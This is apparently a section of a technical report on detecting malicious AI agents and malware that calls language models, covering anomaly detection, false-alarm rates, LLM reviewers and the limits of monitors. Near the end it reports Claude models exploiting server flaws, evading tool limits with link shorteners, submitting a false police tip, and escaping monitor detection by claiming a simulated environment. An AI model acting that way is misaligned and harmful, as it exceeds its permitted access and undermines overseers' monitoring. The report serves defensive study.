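Measured in kilobytes, the small upload looks 12 times as normal as the large one. On a logarithmic scale, the large upload looks 8 times as normal as the small one. Both scales contain the same information, and an operator could reasonably choose either. The general rule for a single measurement $x$ and an invertible change of scale $f$ is

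$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Le Lan and Dinh use the version for many measurements to prove that density can produce practically any ranking. Any continuous score that stays above some positive number equals the density of the data under some invertible re-encoding. Fixing the overall shape of the distribution doesn't prevent this kind of change, because with two or more measurements, another re-encoding can swap the densities of any two chosen points while keeping that shape the same.

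In one example, an image consists almost entirely of black pixels, with a few white ones that a person would call anomalous. The black pixels are 1,000 times as common but spread over 1,000 times as many shades, so both colours have the same density. Similarly, an undiscovered theft that recurs in exactly the same form in the recordings could look normal, because identical repeats can have a high density even when they are rare.

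Tool calls are discrete, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but the choice of categories causes a similar problem. Suppose the invoice assistant sends 95% of its e-mail evenly to 50 colleagues and 5% to one supplier. If the detector counts each address separately, each colleague has a probability of 1.9% and the supplier, at 5%, is the most normal recipient. If it groups addresses into internal and external, external mail is the rare case.

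Le Lan and Dinh think it is more promising to divide the benign density by a second density that represents a guess about anomalies. Re-encoding changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ideal detector, which sets the ceiling, makes the same kind of comparison between $Q(x)$ and $P(x)$. The guess may be wrong, but the operator has to make one, because a proof that Le Lan and Dinh cite shows that no test can distinguish a known distribution from a completely unspecified alternative better than chance.

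The theorem shows only that some encodings are bad, and these may not include the usual ones. In Xiao and Fan's tests, embeddings detected changes of subject well because they placed different subjects far apart. This amounted to an unstated assumption about anomalies, and it was nearly useless for detecting changes of attitude.

### Learning from benign examples alone

Related theoretical work examines when a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar data from familiar examples. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a strict definition of success. As the number of familiar examples grows, a single algorithm must get as close as desired to the lowest error rate available to its family of detectors, and it must do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

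If every pair of benign and malicious distributions is allowed, no algorithm succeeds, except with a trivial family of detectors that all give the same answer. One reason is that benign and malicious applications can produce the same observation. Suppose 10% of benign applications and 40% of malicious ones produce it. If one application in a hundred is malicious, flagging the observation produces false alarms for 9.9% of all applications, while ignoring it misses 0.4%. If half are malicious, flagging it causes errors in 5% of cases and ignoring it in 20%. The benign recordings are the same in both situations, so training on them can't determine which rule has the lower error rate. For ordinary neural-network detectors with a single familiar class, Fang and colleagues prove that one overlapping pair is enough to make the problem unlearnable.

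The theorem rules out only a guarantee that the algorithm will find the detector with the fewest errors. An operator who accepts a fixed false-positive rate can still build a useful detector for overlapping data.

The problem can remain even when benign and malicious applications never produce the same observation, because a finite set of recordings has gaps, and a new observation in a gap could come from either group. For the network-based detectors in the study, learning is possible across all non-overlapping pairs only if the number of possible observations is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so ranking applications instead of classifying them doesn't avoid the problem.

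A guaranteed distance between the groups helps. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) analyses the case in which malicious observations always lie more than some distance $\tau$ from benign ones. A detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a recorded benign example and flag the rest. It never misses a malicious observation, and its false alarms become rarer as the recordings fill in the benign region. Unless benign behaviour stays within a region of limited size, the operator may be unable to calculate in advance an upper limit on the number of recordings needed. Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper by showing that a lack of overlap alone isn't enough, even if the detector may take as many examples as each case requires.

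The distance between two runs depends on what the log records. Runs A and C are identical in a log of tool names, so the distance between them is zero. Adding a field that shows whether the company has approved the recipient clearly separates them. An operator usually gains more from choosing such a field than from choosing a better learning algorithm.

### An agent and its twin

Canale and Soulis studied a case in which the distance is exactly zero. They describe the footprint of a program $p$ on a computer as

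$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p)).$$

The behaviour $\beta$ covers the processes that the program starts, its file activity, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. The identity $\iota$ covers names, such as the software's publisher or the remote service's address. Two programs are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A script that sends requests to a language model and runs commands has a twin that sends the same pattern of requests to an ordinary web service. Any detector that uses only $\beta$ must either miss the script or flag its twin.

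To test this, they ran 24 small workloads five times each on one Windows laptop. Twelve were synthetic agents, and three were AI components that weren't agents by themselves: a program that loads a local model, an MCP server, and a client with no tools. The other nine were benign workloads. Three of these were behavioural twins, which ran the agents' scripts against two software package services and Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's business software. The other six were mostly ordinary programming tasks, such as installing a package.

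| Detector | Agents detected | Benign workloads flagged | TPR minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0/12 | 0/9 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a web connection and a command shell | 9/12 | 4/9 | 0.31 |
| Any program with a web connection and a command shell | 10/12 | 4/9 | 0.39 |
| Agent Detector | 12/12 | 0/9 | 1.00 |

The counts show what each detector did in most of the five repetitions. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. Agent Detector, which Canale and Soulis built, also looks for signs of a known model service, and this check was enough to separate the agents from their twins. It also reported all three AI components. Of these, each behavioural rule flagged only the MCP server.

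The perfect score probably overstates Agent Detector's accuracy. Earlier versions flagged one benign workload and missed four agents, and Canale and Soulis fixed both faults before running the final test on the same workloads. Even then, Agent Detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five repetitions. With only nine benign workloads, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 0% to 34%.

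The behavioural rules were also very simple. Canale and Soulis concede that richer features, such as the rhythm of a streamed model reply or the delay between the end of a reply and the next command, might separate real agents from real automation. Their tests couldn't measure either feature because the synthetic agents used invalid keys, so the hosted models rejected every request and never streamed a reply. A script that contacts a real package service wouldn't receive a reply token by token, so its behaviour would differ from a working agent's. In other experiments, classifiers have identified the model behind a connection from its traffic patterns. The two rules therefore failed partly because of their own limitations, although the theorem about twins still sets a limit in principle for programs that truly match.

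#### Identity expires

Agent Detector's main weakness is that it scans a computer only at intervals. Some providers have their own network addresses, which identify them permanently. Others share addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector has to identify them from the computer's DNS cache, a temporary list of recently looked-up names. Canale and Soulis kept agents connected to four providers that share addresses for six minutes. Agent Detector identified the provider in 168 of 288 scans, but in none of those made after 295 seconds, although every connection was still open. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that holds one connection open for a long time.

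An agent that works in bursts is also hard to catch. One synthetic agent contacted its model every ten seconds and closed each connection after five. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 randomly timed scans (38%). It always missed an agent that had run for five seconds and finished before the scan. Continuous recording would prevent most of these misses, but it uses more resources than a single scan, which takes about 0.15 seconds.

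Agent Detector finds agents, not malicious software. A helpful coding assistant and an agent that steals files may contact the same provider and start the same kind of shell. The tool is meant to find agents that the company hasn't approved, so it would be right to report both.

### Malware that calls a model

An application that uses a hosted model normally needs a prompt and an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. Both can leave evidence in the program file. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, used this evidence to look for malware. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a 2025 conference talk by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes the search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files.

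The search for keys found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of the files were harmless programs with leaked keys, and some were malware. A key shows that a program can use a model, as identity did in the experiment with twins, but it reveals little about the program's purpose.

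The second search looked for prompts, and a small language model judged whether their intent was malicious. This search led SentinelLABS to MalTerminal, a program that asks GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an attacker remote control. MalTerminal may be the oldest known malware with an embedded language model. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* dates it to before November 2023, because the program uses a model interface that OpenAI has since retired.

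A malicious prompt doesn't prove that the program's owner is a criminal. MalTerminal, for example, may be a demonstration or a red team's tool. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone has used it in an attack, though eSecurity Planet treats it as a sign that attackers are experimenting with models.

PromptLock, apparent ransomware that the security company ESET discovered in August 2025, is a clearer example. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as an academic research prototype. Its prompts contained the same requests a criminal's would, so reading them couldn't show that it came from a laboratory. According to eSecurity Planet, PromptLock also used a local model, so a tool such as Agent Detector would have had no remote model service to identify.

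#### One model host for two purposes

A monitor can correctly identify the service a program contacts and still fail to tell that the program is malicious, as the LAMEHUG malware shows. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, reported LAMEHUG in July 2025, after it had been emailed to government officials. The Hacker News (2025) quotes CERT-UA's finding that the program sent fixed text descriptions to a Qwen coding model on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running models. It then executed the commands the model returned.

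Some copies of the malware posed as an image generator. In Splunk's analysis, one of these did offer to generate images through Hugging Face, while a separate part of the program requested commands from the same host. A detector that checked only the remote host would find one that fits an image generator. The prompts for images and commands were different, but a network monitor would have had to decrypt the traffic to read them.

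The effects were easier to recognise. LAMEHUG gathered details about the computer and its network, copied documents in bulk and sent them to the attacker's server, none of which an image generator needs to do. Splunk published 14 detection rules, mostly for such effects, but acknowledges that administrators often run some of the same commands. Another of its rules flags scripts and command shells that look up Hugging Face's address, so it would also flag a legitimate Python program that uses a model there. Benign agents already trigger many rules written for human intruders, so an effect is most informative when the monitor can also compare it with what the program is supposed to do.

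Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) provides evidence that ordinary effect-based detection is good enough. Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found 12 of them on customers' computers. The company's software raised alerts for all 12, and Unit 42 concludes that AI-enabled malware doesn't require new detection methods.

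The conclusion goes further than the data when applied to malware that calls a model. Most of the 12 samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a person probably wrote with a language model's help. The others were conventional malware with AI-themed lures or AI-assisted delivery. Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while it ran, and its records from customers' computers end in June 2025, just before CERT-UA's report on LAMEHUG. Two samples did carry digital signatures that made them look like legitimate software, including one in the name of Dropbox, so a signature isn't sufficient proof of an application's identity.

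#### Requests that no model would expect

An undated report by Akamai, a web delivery and security company, describes malware that disguised its traffic as requests to a language model. The malware contacted a web address ending in `/v1/chat/completions`, the path that OpenAI introduced and many other providers copied. A normal request to that path contains an authorisation key, a model name and a list of messages. The malware's requests had none of these and instead carried an encoded string. The server's replies contained instructions for controlling the victim's computer.

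Akamai compared the requests with traffic at 151 customer endpoints that use the same path. Traffic at all 151 broadly followed the usual format, though some used slightly different field names. The path is weak evidence because anyone can use it on any server, but a monitor that reads the request can check whether it makes sense for a language model. There is no formal standard, so some legitimate endpoints could still break the pattern, up to about 2% if the 151 were a fair sample. The check also wouldn't have caught LAMEHUG, which sent properly formed requests to a real model.

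#### Marking the documents

The model provider can check whether anyone was supposed to submit a particular document, which cannot be determined from the program or the network. Raz and colleagues hide a cryptographic identifier in the text of selected company files. A participating provider looks for such identifiers before passing any text to the model, and blocks the request if it finds one.

The researchers recovered the identifier in every test where the text went through ordinary handling and clean-up. Their strongest version still worked in 97% of cases after deliberate attempts to remove the identifier. There were no false matches. In a simulated ransomware attack modelled on PromptLock, the filter stopped the program while it was still examining files, before it encrypted any.

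This kind of alarm shows that a protected document reached a provider, but not whether the sender was malicious. An employee who pasted the same document into a chatbot for a summary would also set it off, which is the right result for a company that forbids both. The filter works only if the provider cooperates, and a program with a local model, like the original PromptLock, wouldn't send the document to a provider.

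### Code inside a model file

An application can also become malicious through the model file it loads. Some file formats allow code to run when software opens the file, so a downloaded model can attack the computer before it generates any text. Most scanners look for suspicious functions inside the file without running it. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) instead run each model in isolation and record its effects.

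The ModelShield system has two connected recorders. One wraps the functions that load and run models, and marks each thread of execution while such a function is active. The other traces system calls from inside the kernel and attaches the mark to each call, including those from child processes. The marks show whether the model or the surrounding software caused an action. ModelShield then compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. This is misuse detection, although the patterns describe effects rather than the text of a file.

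The marks matter because the same call can be benign or malicious. Machine-learning software often reads information about the processor to choose the fastest routines, but an attacker may read the same information to study the computer. An earlier system recorded suspicious calls without this context, and 84% of the models it flagged were false positives.

Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between March and May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, where they made up about one in 2,600 of the models scanned. Two contained real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and users had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield detected it. Four existing scanners detected between 29% and 93% of the 41.

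These percentages don't show how many malicious models ModelShield itself missed, because the 41 are the ones it found. On a separate labelled dataset, it had no false positives and missed only files whose code did nothing harmful during the test. These could include files with code that waits for a particular input. The median scan took 12.3 seconds, which is slow for a file scanner but practical for a platform that checks each upload once.

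ModelShield works well partly because loading a model is a narrow task. It involves reading data and filling memory, but should rarely require a connection to an unknown computer. Normal behaviour is therefore much better known than for an agent whose users ask it to open connections and start programs. DynaHug, an anomaly detector that learns the usual system calls from benign models, has the same advantage, but it could analyse only 12% of the 41 models because it supports just one family of file formats. Neither tool would catch run C, where the model file is clean and the harmful instruction arrives by e-mail.

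### Which evidence separates which cases

| Added evidence | Cases it separates | Cases it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the program or remote service | An agent from its behavioural twin | LAMEHUG's image requests from its command requests |
| Content of prompts and requests | MalTerminal from a harmless program with a leaked key; Akamai's malware from a real model client | A criminal's tool from a research prototype with the same prompts |
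| Authorisation | A red team's exercise from a break-in | Two permitted actions with different motives |
| Effects on files, processes and connections | LAMEHUG from an ordinary image generator; a malicious model file from a clean one | A legitimate update to an agent's memory from a poisoned one of the same size |

Two kinds of evidence can identify malicious programs together even when neither helps alone. Suppose a company has equal numbers of image generators and backup programs. The benign image generators never copy documents, and the benign backup programs always do. A malicious version of each does the opposite. If a monitor records only the type of program, or only whether documents were copied, the total variation distance between benign and malicious programs is 0. If it records both, the distance is 1, because image generators that copy documents and backup programs that don't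 are always malicious. Real programs are harder to separate, but LAMEHUG was also suspicious because of the combination of its type and its behaviour.

For the invoice assistant, authorisation is the most useful addition. The company may have an outside auditor, and a legitimate e-mail with a supplier's bank details could match run C in everything except the address. The prompt wouldn't identify the right address if an employee had only asked the assistant to "send the auditor what they need". A list of approved recipients that the assistant can't edit would show which address is genuine.

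Some malicious and benign cases can't be told apart even with all four kinds of evidence. An employee may ask the assistant to send supplier records to an approved accountant for an audit, or make the same request because the accountant has agreed to sell the records. The program, prompt, permission and effect are the same in both cases, so the total variation distance between them is zero at the moment of sending. The company can limit how many records each request may include, but it can't determine the motive from the assistant's traces.

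## Setting thresholds, and how many alarms are false

Suppose a detector with access to the right records gives the invoice assistant's latest run a score of 4.1. Someone still has to decide whether that is high enough to interrupt an employee. The score means little by itself because detectors measure different things, such as surprise or distance between embeddings. The operator can interpret it by comparing it with the scores of benign runs.

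### From a score to a p-value

The accounts department sets aside $n$ benign runs, called calibration runs, and scores them. It can't reuse the runs that built the baseline, because a baseline usually fits its own training data better than new data. If the calibration scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a new run scores $s$, the conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s\}}{n+1}.$$

If two of 99 calibration runs score 4.1 or more, the new run's p-value is 3/100. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$.

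If the new run is benign and resembles the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all $n+1$ scores. With 100 scores, it has a 3% chance of ranking in the top three, and ties can only make an alarm less likely. The false-positive rate is therefore at most $\alpha$ for any detector and any distribution of scores.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the new run itself, so the p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$. With 99 calibration runs the minimum is 1%, so if the department sets $\alpha$ at 0.5%, the detector will never raise an alarm, even for a run that mails out the whole supplier database. The only remedy within this method is to add more calibration runs.

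The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the department might have collected. With 99 runs and $\alpha$ at 1%, about one set in 20 gives an actual false-positive rate of 3% or more.

The assumption that new benign runs resemble the calibration runs can be hard to satisfy. It fails when there is drift or a burst of unusual but legitimate requests at the end of the financial year. The department can check the assumption by looking at recent p-values. If nearly all runs are benign, no more than about 10% should have p-values of 0.1 or less. If 30% do, the calibration set is probably out of date.

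A well-chosen threshold doesn't help a detector that measures the wrong thing. Run C scored zero when the score was distance from run A's tool order, so its p-value would be 1.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The chance that a run is malicious depends both on its p-value and on how common malicious runs are, which is their base rate. A p-value of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that a run has a 99% chance of being malicious. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces the problem with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

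For a detector, let $I$ be an intrusion and $A$ an alarm. Bayes' rule says that the probability of an intrusion, given an alarm, is

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}.$$

An intrusion with an alarm has probability $P(I)\,P(A \mid I)$. An alarm can come from an intrusion or from benign activity, so

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}.$$

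Here $P(A \mid I)$ is the true-positive rate and $P(A \mid \neg I)$ the false-positive rate. The result is the detector's precision.

Axelsson imagined a site where a few tens of workstations produce 1,000,000 audit records a day, and two intrusions a day affect ten records each. The probability that a record is part of an intrusion, $P(I)$, is then 20 in a million, or $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are true |
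|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Precision barely changes when the detector misses 30% of intrusions, but it becomes very low when the false-positive rate rises a hundredfold. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so at the rates in the last row the detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day for two real intrusions.

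Axelsson aimed for half the alarms to be true and suspected that even this allowed too many false ones. Nobody had measured how many false alarms a computer security officer would tolerate, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have stopped trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false.

The argument applies to some anomaly detectors more than others. Axelsson accepts that someone using a stolen identity may affect more than one event, and that several weak signals together can be convincing. Tests over many runs also combine weak signals. But the theft in run C takes a single tool call in a single run, so the detector has only one chance to catch it.

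### A service with 100,000 runs a day

Consider an illustrative service that handles 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are malicious. It uses a detector with a true-positive rate of 0.927 and a false-positive rate of 0.071, the rates of the XGBoost classifier in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. Each day the detector flags

$$10 \times 0.927 \approx 9 \text{ malicious runs and } 99{,}990 \times 0.071 \approx 7{,}100 \text{ benign ones.}$$

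This detector has an AUROC of 0.975, but only about one in 770 of its alarms is true. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, the service needs 74 analysts working eight-hour days to read them all.

For half the alarms to be true, false alarms have to fall to 9.27 a day, a false-positive rate of $9.27/99{,}990$, or about 1 in 10,800. The last column of the table shows how many benign runs conformal calibration needs before an alarm at that rate is possible.

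| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true | Calibration runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 7,100 | 0.13% | 14 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.5% | 999 |
| 1 in 10,800 | 9 | 50% | about 10,800 |

The table is optimistic because it keeps the true-positive rate at 0.927, while a stricter threshold will usually miss more attacks. If the detector caught only half the attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 1 in 20,000 for half the alarms to be true. The classifier's benchmark contains only 605 benign sessions, too few to show whether the classifier can achieve that rate.

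Calibrating on 10,800 runs guarantees the target false-positive rate only on average. A particular calibration set of that size has a 37% chance of giving a higher rate. Staying below the target with 95% confidence requires about 32,000 runs.

A busy service collects 10,800 runs in under three hours, but its operators also have to know that those runs are benign. If one run in 10,000 is malicious, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one attack. With so few runs, the detector raises an alarm only when a new run scores higher than every calibration run, so one unnoticed attack with a high score can raise the threshold above most later attacks. Someone therefore has to review at least the highest-scoring calibration runs.

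The accounts department, by contrast, handles only 20 invoices a day, so it would need more than two years to collect 10,800 runs. The model or the tools would almost certainly change before it finished.

### A detector that passed nothing as benign

Real detectors can have much higher false-positive rates than the one in this example. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model to find attacks that unfold over several steps. The model reads traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Del Rosario fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter security model on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces, and then on two small additional sets.

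The model improved from 42.9% to 74.3% on a 70-question multiple-choice test about security. Del Rosario then gave it 30 workflow traces to classify as benign, suspicious or malicious:

| Actual type | Called malicious | Called suspicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 malicious traces | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 benign traces | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The model labeled 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious, which gives the reported false-positive rate of 66.7%. With so few traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 88%. But the exact rate hardly matters, because the model labeled benign traces malicious slightly more often than it did real attacks. It flagged every trace, benign or not, if "suspicious" also counts as an alarm.

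In one false alarm, a workflow queried a database, generated a PDF and e-mailed the report, and the model labelled this data exfiltration. The invoice assistant's ordinary work is very similar.

Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. Few examples showed ordinary workflows, so the model learned to treat almost any sequence of several actions as a threat. The 90% estimate looks too high, because the published breakdown includes about 19,000 examples on general helpfulness and factual accuracy, nearly a quarter of the total. But those examples don't show ordinary workflows either, so the explanation is still plausible.

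If 90% of the training examples are attacks, the odds of an attack are 9 to 1 in training, but 1 to 9,999 in the service with 100,000 runs. By Bayes' rule, a model that still used the training odds in that service would overstate the odds of an attack by a factor of about 90,000.

Del Rosario tried to correct the bias with a better prompt, which included a statement that most business workflows are benign, signs of benign and malicious activity, and a worked example of each. The reported accuracy and error rates didn't change. Del Rosario proposed retraining on 80,000 benign and 80,000 malicious workflows but didn't do it, so nobody has tested whether balanced data would fix the problem.

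### Reducing the number of false alarms

#### Grouping alerts

An operator can group alarms that probably have the same cause, such as a shared document, tool or workflow. If the 7,100 false alarms fall into groups of 50 on average, analysts review about 140 groups. This works well if a few legitimate workflows cause most of the alarms, because an analyst only has to recognise each workflow once.

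The unit being scored affects the false-alarm rate even before any grouping. False alarms add up within a run, as they did for STIDE. Testing 20 tool calls separately at a 1% false-positive rate would flag 18% of benign runs if the errors were independent. Giving each run a single score avoids this buildup.

Grouping doesn't make the detector more accurate. An analyst who dismisses a group after reading three harmless examples will also dismiss any attack inside it. If the service groups alarms by tool, run C could end up among hundreds of legitimate e-mails. Grouping by recipient would keep it separate but produce more groups. Waiting for a group to fill also delays the first alarm.

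#### Narrower scope

The service could instead apply the detector only where an attack would do the most harm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 runs e-mail someone outside the company, and these include 9 of the 10 malicious runs. Limiting the detector to them raises the base rate from 0.01% to 0.45%. At the same error rates, the detector would raise about 8 true alarms and 141 false ones a day, so roughly one alarm in 18 would be true.

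The tenth attack now goes unnoticed, and an attacker who learns the rule can attack another way. The error rates may also get worse. If the detector partly relied on whether a run sent outside mail, that information no longer helps, because every run it now examines sends it.

#### A second model as reviewer

A language model can review each flagged run before a person does. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such reviewers are by testing 22 models on 3,010 samples. Half the samples were misbehaviour and half were benign answers to the same tasks. The misbehaviour included harmful answers, insecure code, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and attempts to exploit loopholes in a task.

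Reviewer models missed from less than 10% to about 70% of misbehaviour, and their false-alarm rates varied about as widely. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had low miss rates and moderately higher false-alarm rates, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged benign answers especially often. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better, but operators of busy services may still choose a cheap reviewer.

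The reviewer's instructions also affect the balance between missed problems and false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required the reviewer to quote evidence of misbehaviour, it missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms on benign answers in that category. Quoting evidence helped little with answers swayed by hints, perhaps because no single passage showed the problem.

Fine-tuning a small reviewer, Qwen3-4B, worked only for the kinds of problem it was trained on. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate on that kind of code from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it then missed 86% of the coding answers that exploited loopholes. Training on answers swayed by hints produced low miss rates on almost every kind of problem, but false-alarm rates of 64% to 93%.

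Suppose the service has a good reviewer that misses 10% of attacks and flags 5% of benign runs. If it checks the original detector's alarms, about 8 true alarms and 355 false ones would remain. If the service also limits detection to outside e-mail, 7.5 true alarms and 7 false ones remain. This meets Axelsson's target that half of all alarms be true, without requiring a detector that errs only once in 10,800 runs. However, the system still misses 2 or 3 of the 10 attacks.

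This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is optimistic. Every benign run that reaches the reviewer has already looked suspicious to the detector, so the reviewer will probably flag more than 5% of them. Its miss rate may also be higher on agents, since the benchmark wasn't designed to test injected tool calls like the one in run C.

Anthropic used a two-stage search on a far larger scale in 2026, while investigating Claude models that had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A simple first scan searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, which comprised seven runs, and no others of similar severity. Across 481 million transcripts, a false-positive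 rate of one in a million would produce about 480 false alarms, compared with those seven runs.

A reviewer can also miss an incident by accepting a mistaken explanation. Anthropic replayed the three main incidents through new monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the event, and the monitors missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

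#### Responses cheap enough for mistakes

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on if the response costs little. The original detector gives about 766 false alarms for each true one, so a response that stops the attack is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of more than about 766 times its cost. Asking a user to confirm a recipient might cost 10 cents of working time, so it is worthwhile if the attack would cost more than about $77. Cancelling the run might cost $20 in lost work, so it is worthwhile only if the attack would cost more than about $15,000.

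Confirmations offer less protection if people stop reading them. At a 7.1% false-positive rate, a user with 20 runs a day would get a needless request on most days and might soon approve every request. Axelsson mentions old advice that burglars should bypass an alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly spend a week sending harmless messages that trigger confirmations before starting the real attack.

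### When the alarm comes too late

False alarms also cause delay. If the service's analysts can read 500 alarms a day and about 7,100 arrive, they have 46,000 unread alarms after a week. A new alarm at the end of that queue waits three months. Reading the highest scores first helps if attacks score higher than most false alarms, but an attack with an ordinary score may wait indefinitely.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken during tests and internal work:

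- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. One involved the Philadelphia police. On July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a task that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It filled in a form on a police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder.

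CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted, and the police had not known about it until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The website's filtering had kept it from investigators, which limited the harm long before Anthropic's warning.

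Fortune doesn't report how or when Anthropic discovered the tip, so we can't tell how much of the 81 days went to finding the problem and how much to reporting it. The remedy depends on whether a monitor missed the submission or the company found it early and took weeks to notify the police.

A baseline of past behaviour might not have helped here. The task sent the model to random pages, so unfamiliar websites were normal, and filling in a form was a natural example task. A rule requiring approval before the model submitted any form to a real organisation could have stopped the tip without a baseline.

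Detection can also be delayed because nobody searches the relevant records, and lowering the threshold can't fix that. One of the four cybersecurity incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the set containing this incident, which also came from runs with internet access. Staff noticed the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently.

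Those cybersecurity runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an alarm partway through could have prevented much of the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a classifier that works during a test. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm usually interrupts one test, which staff can run again.

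Run C leaves much less time, and a detector that scores only finished runs would be too late even with no queue. The service with 100,000 runs could hold flagged outside e-mails until someone approves them, and examine its other runs afterwards. At the original error rates it would hold about 150 e-mails a day, and the 141 flagged by mistake would delay the employees waiting for them.
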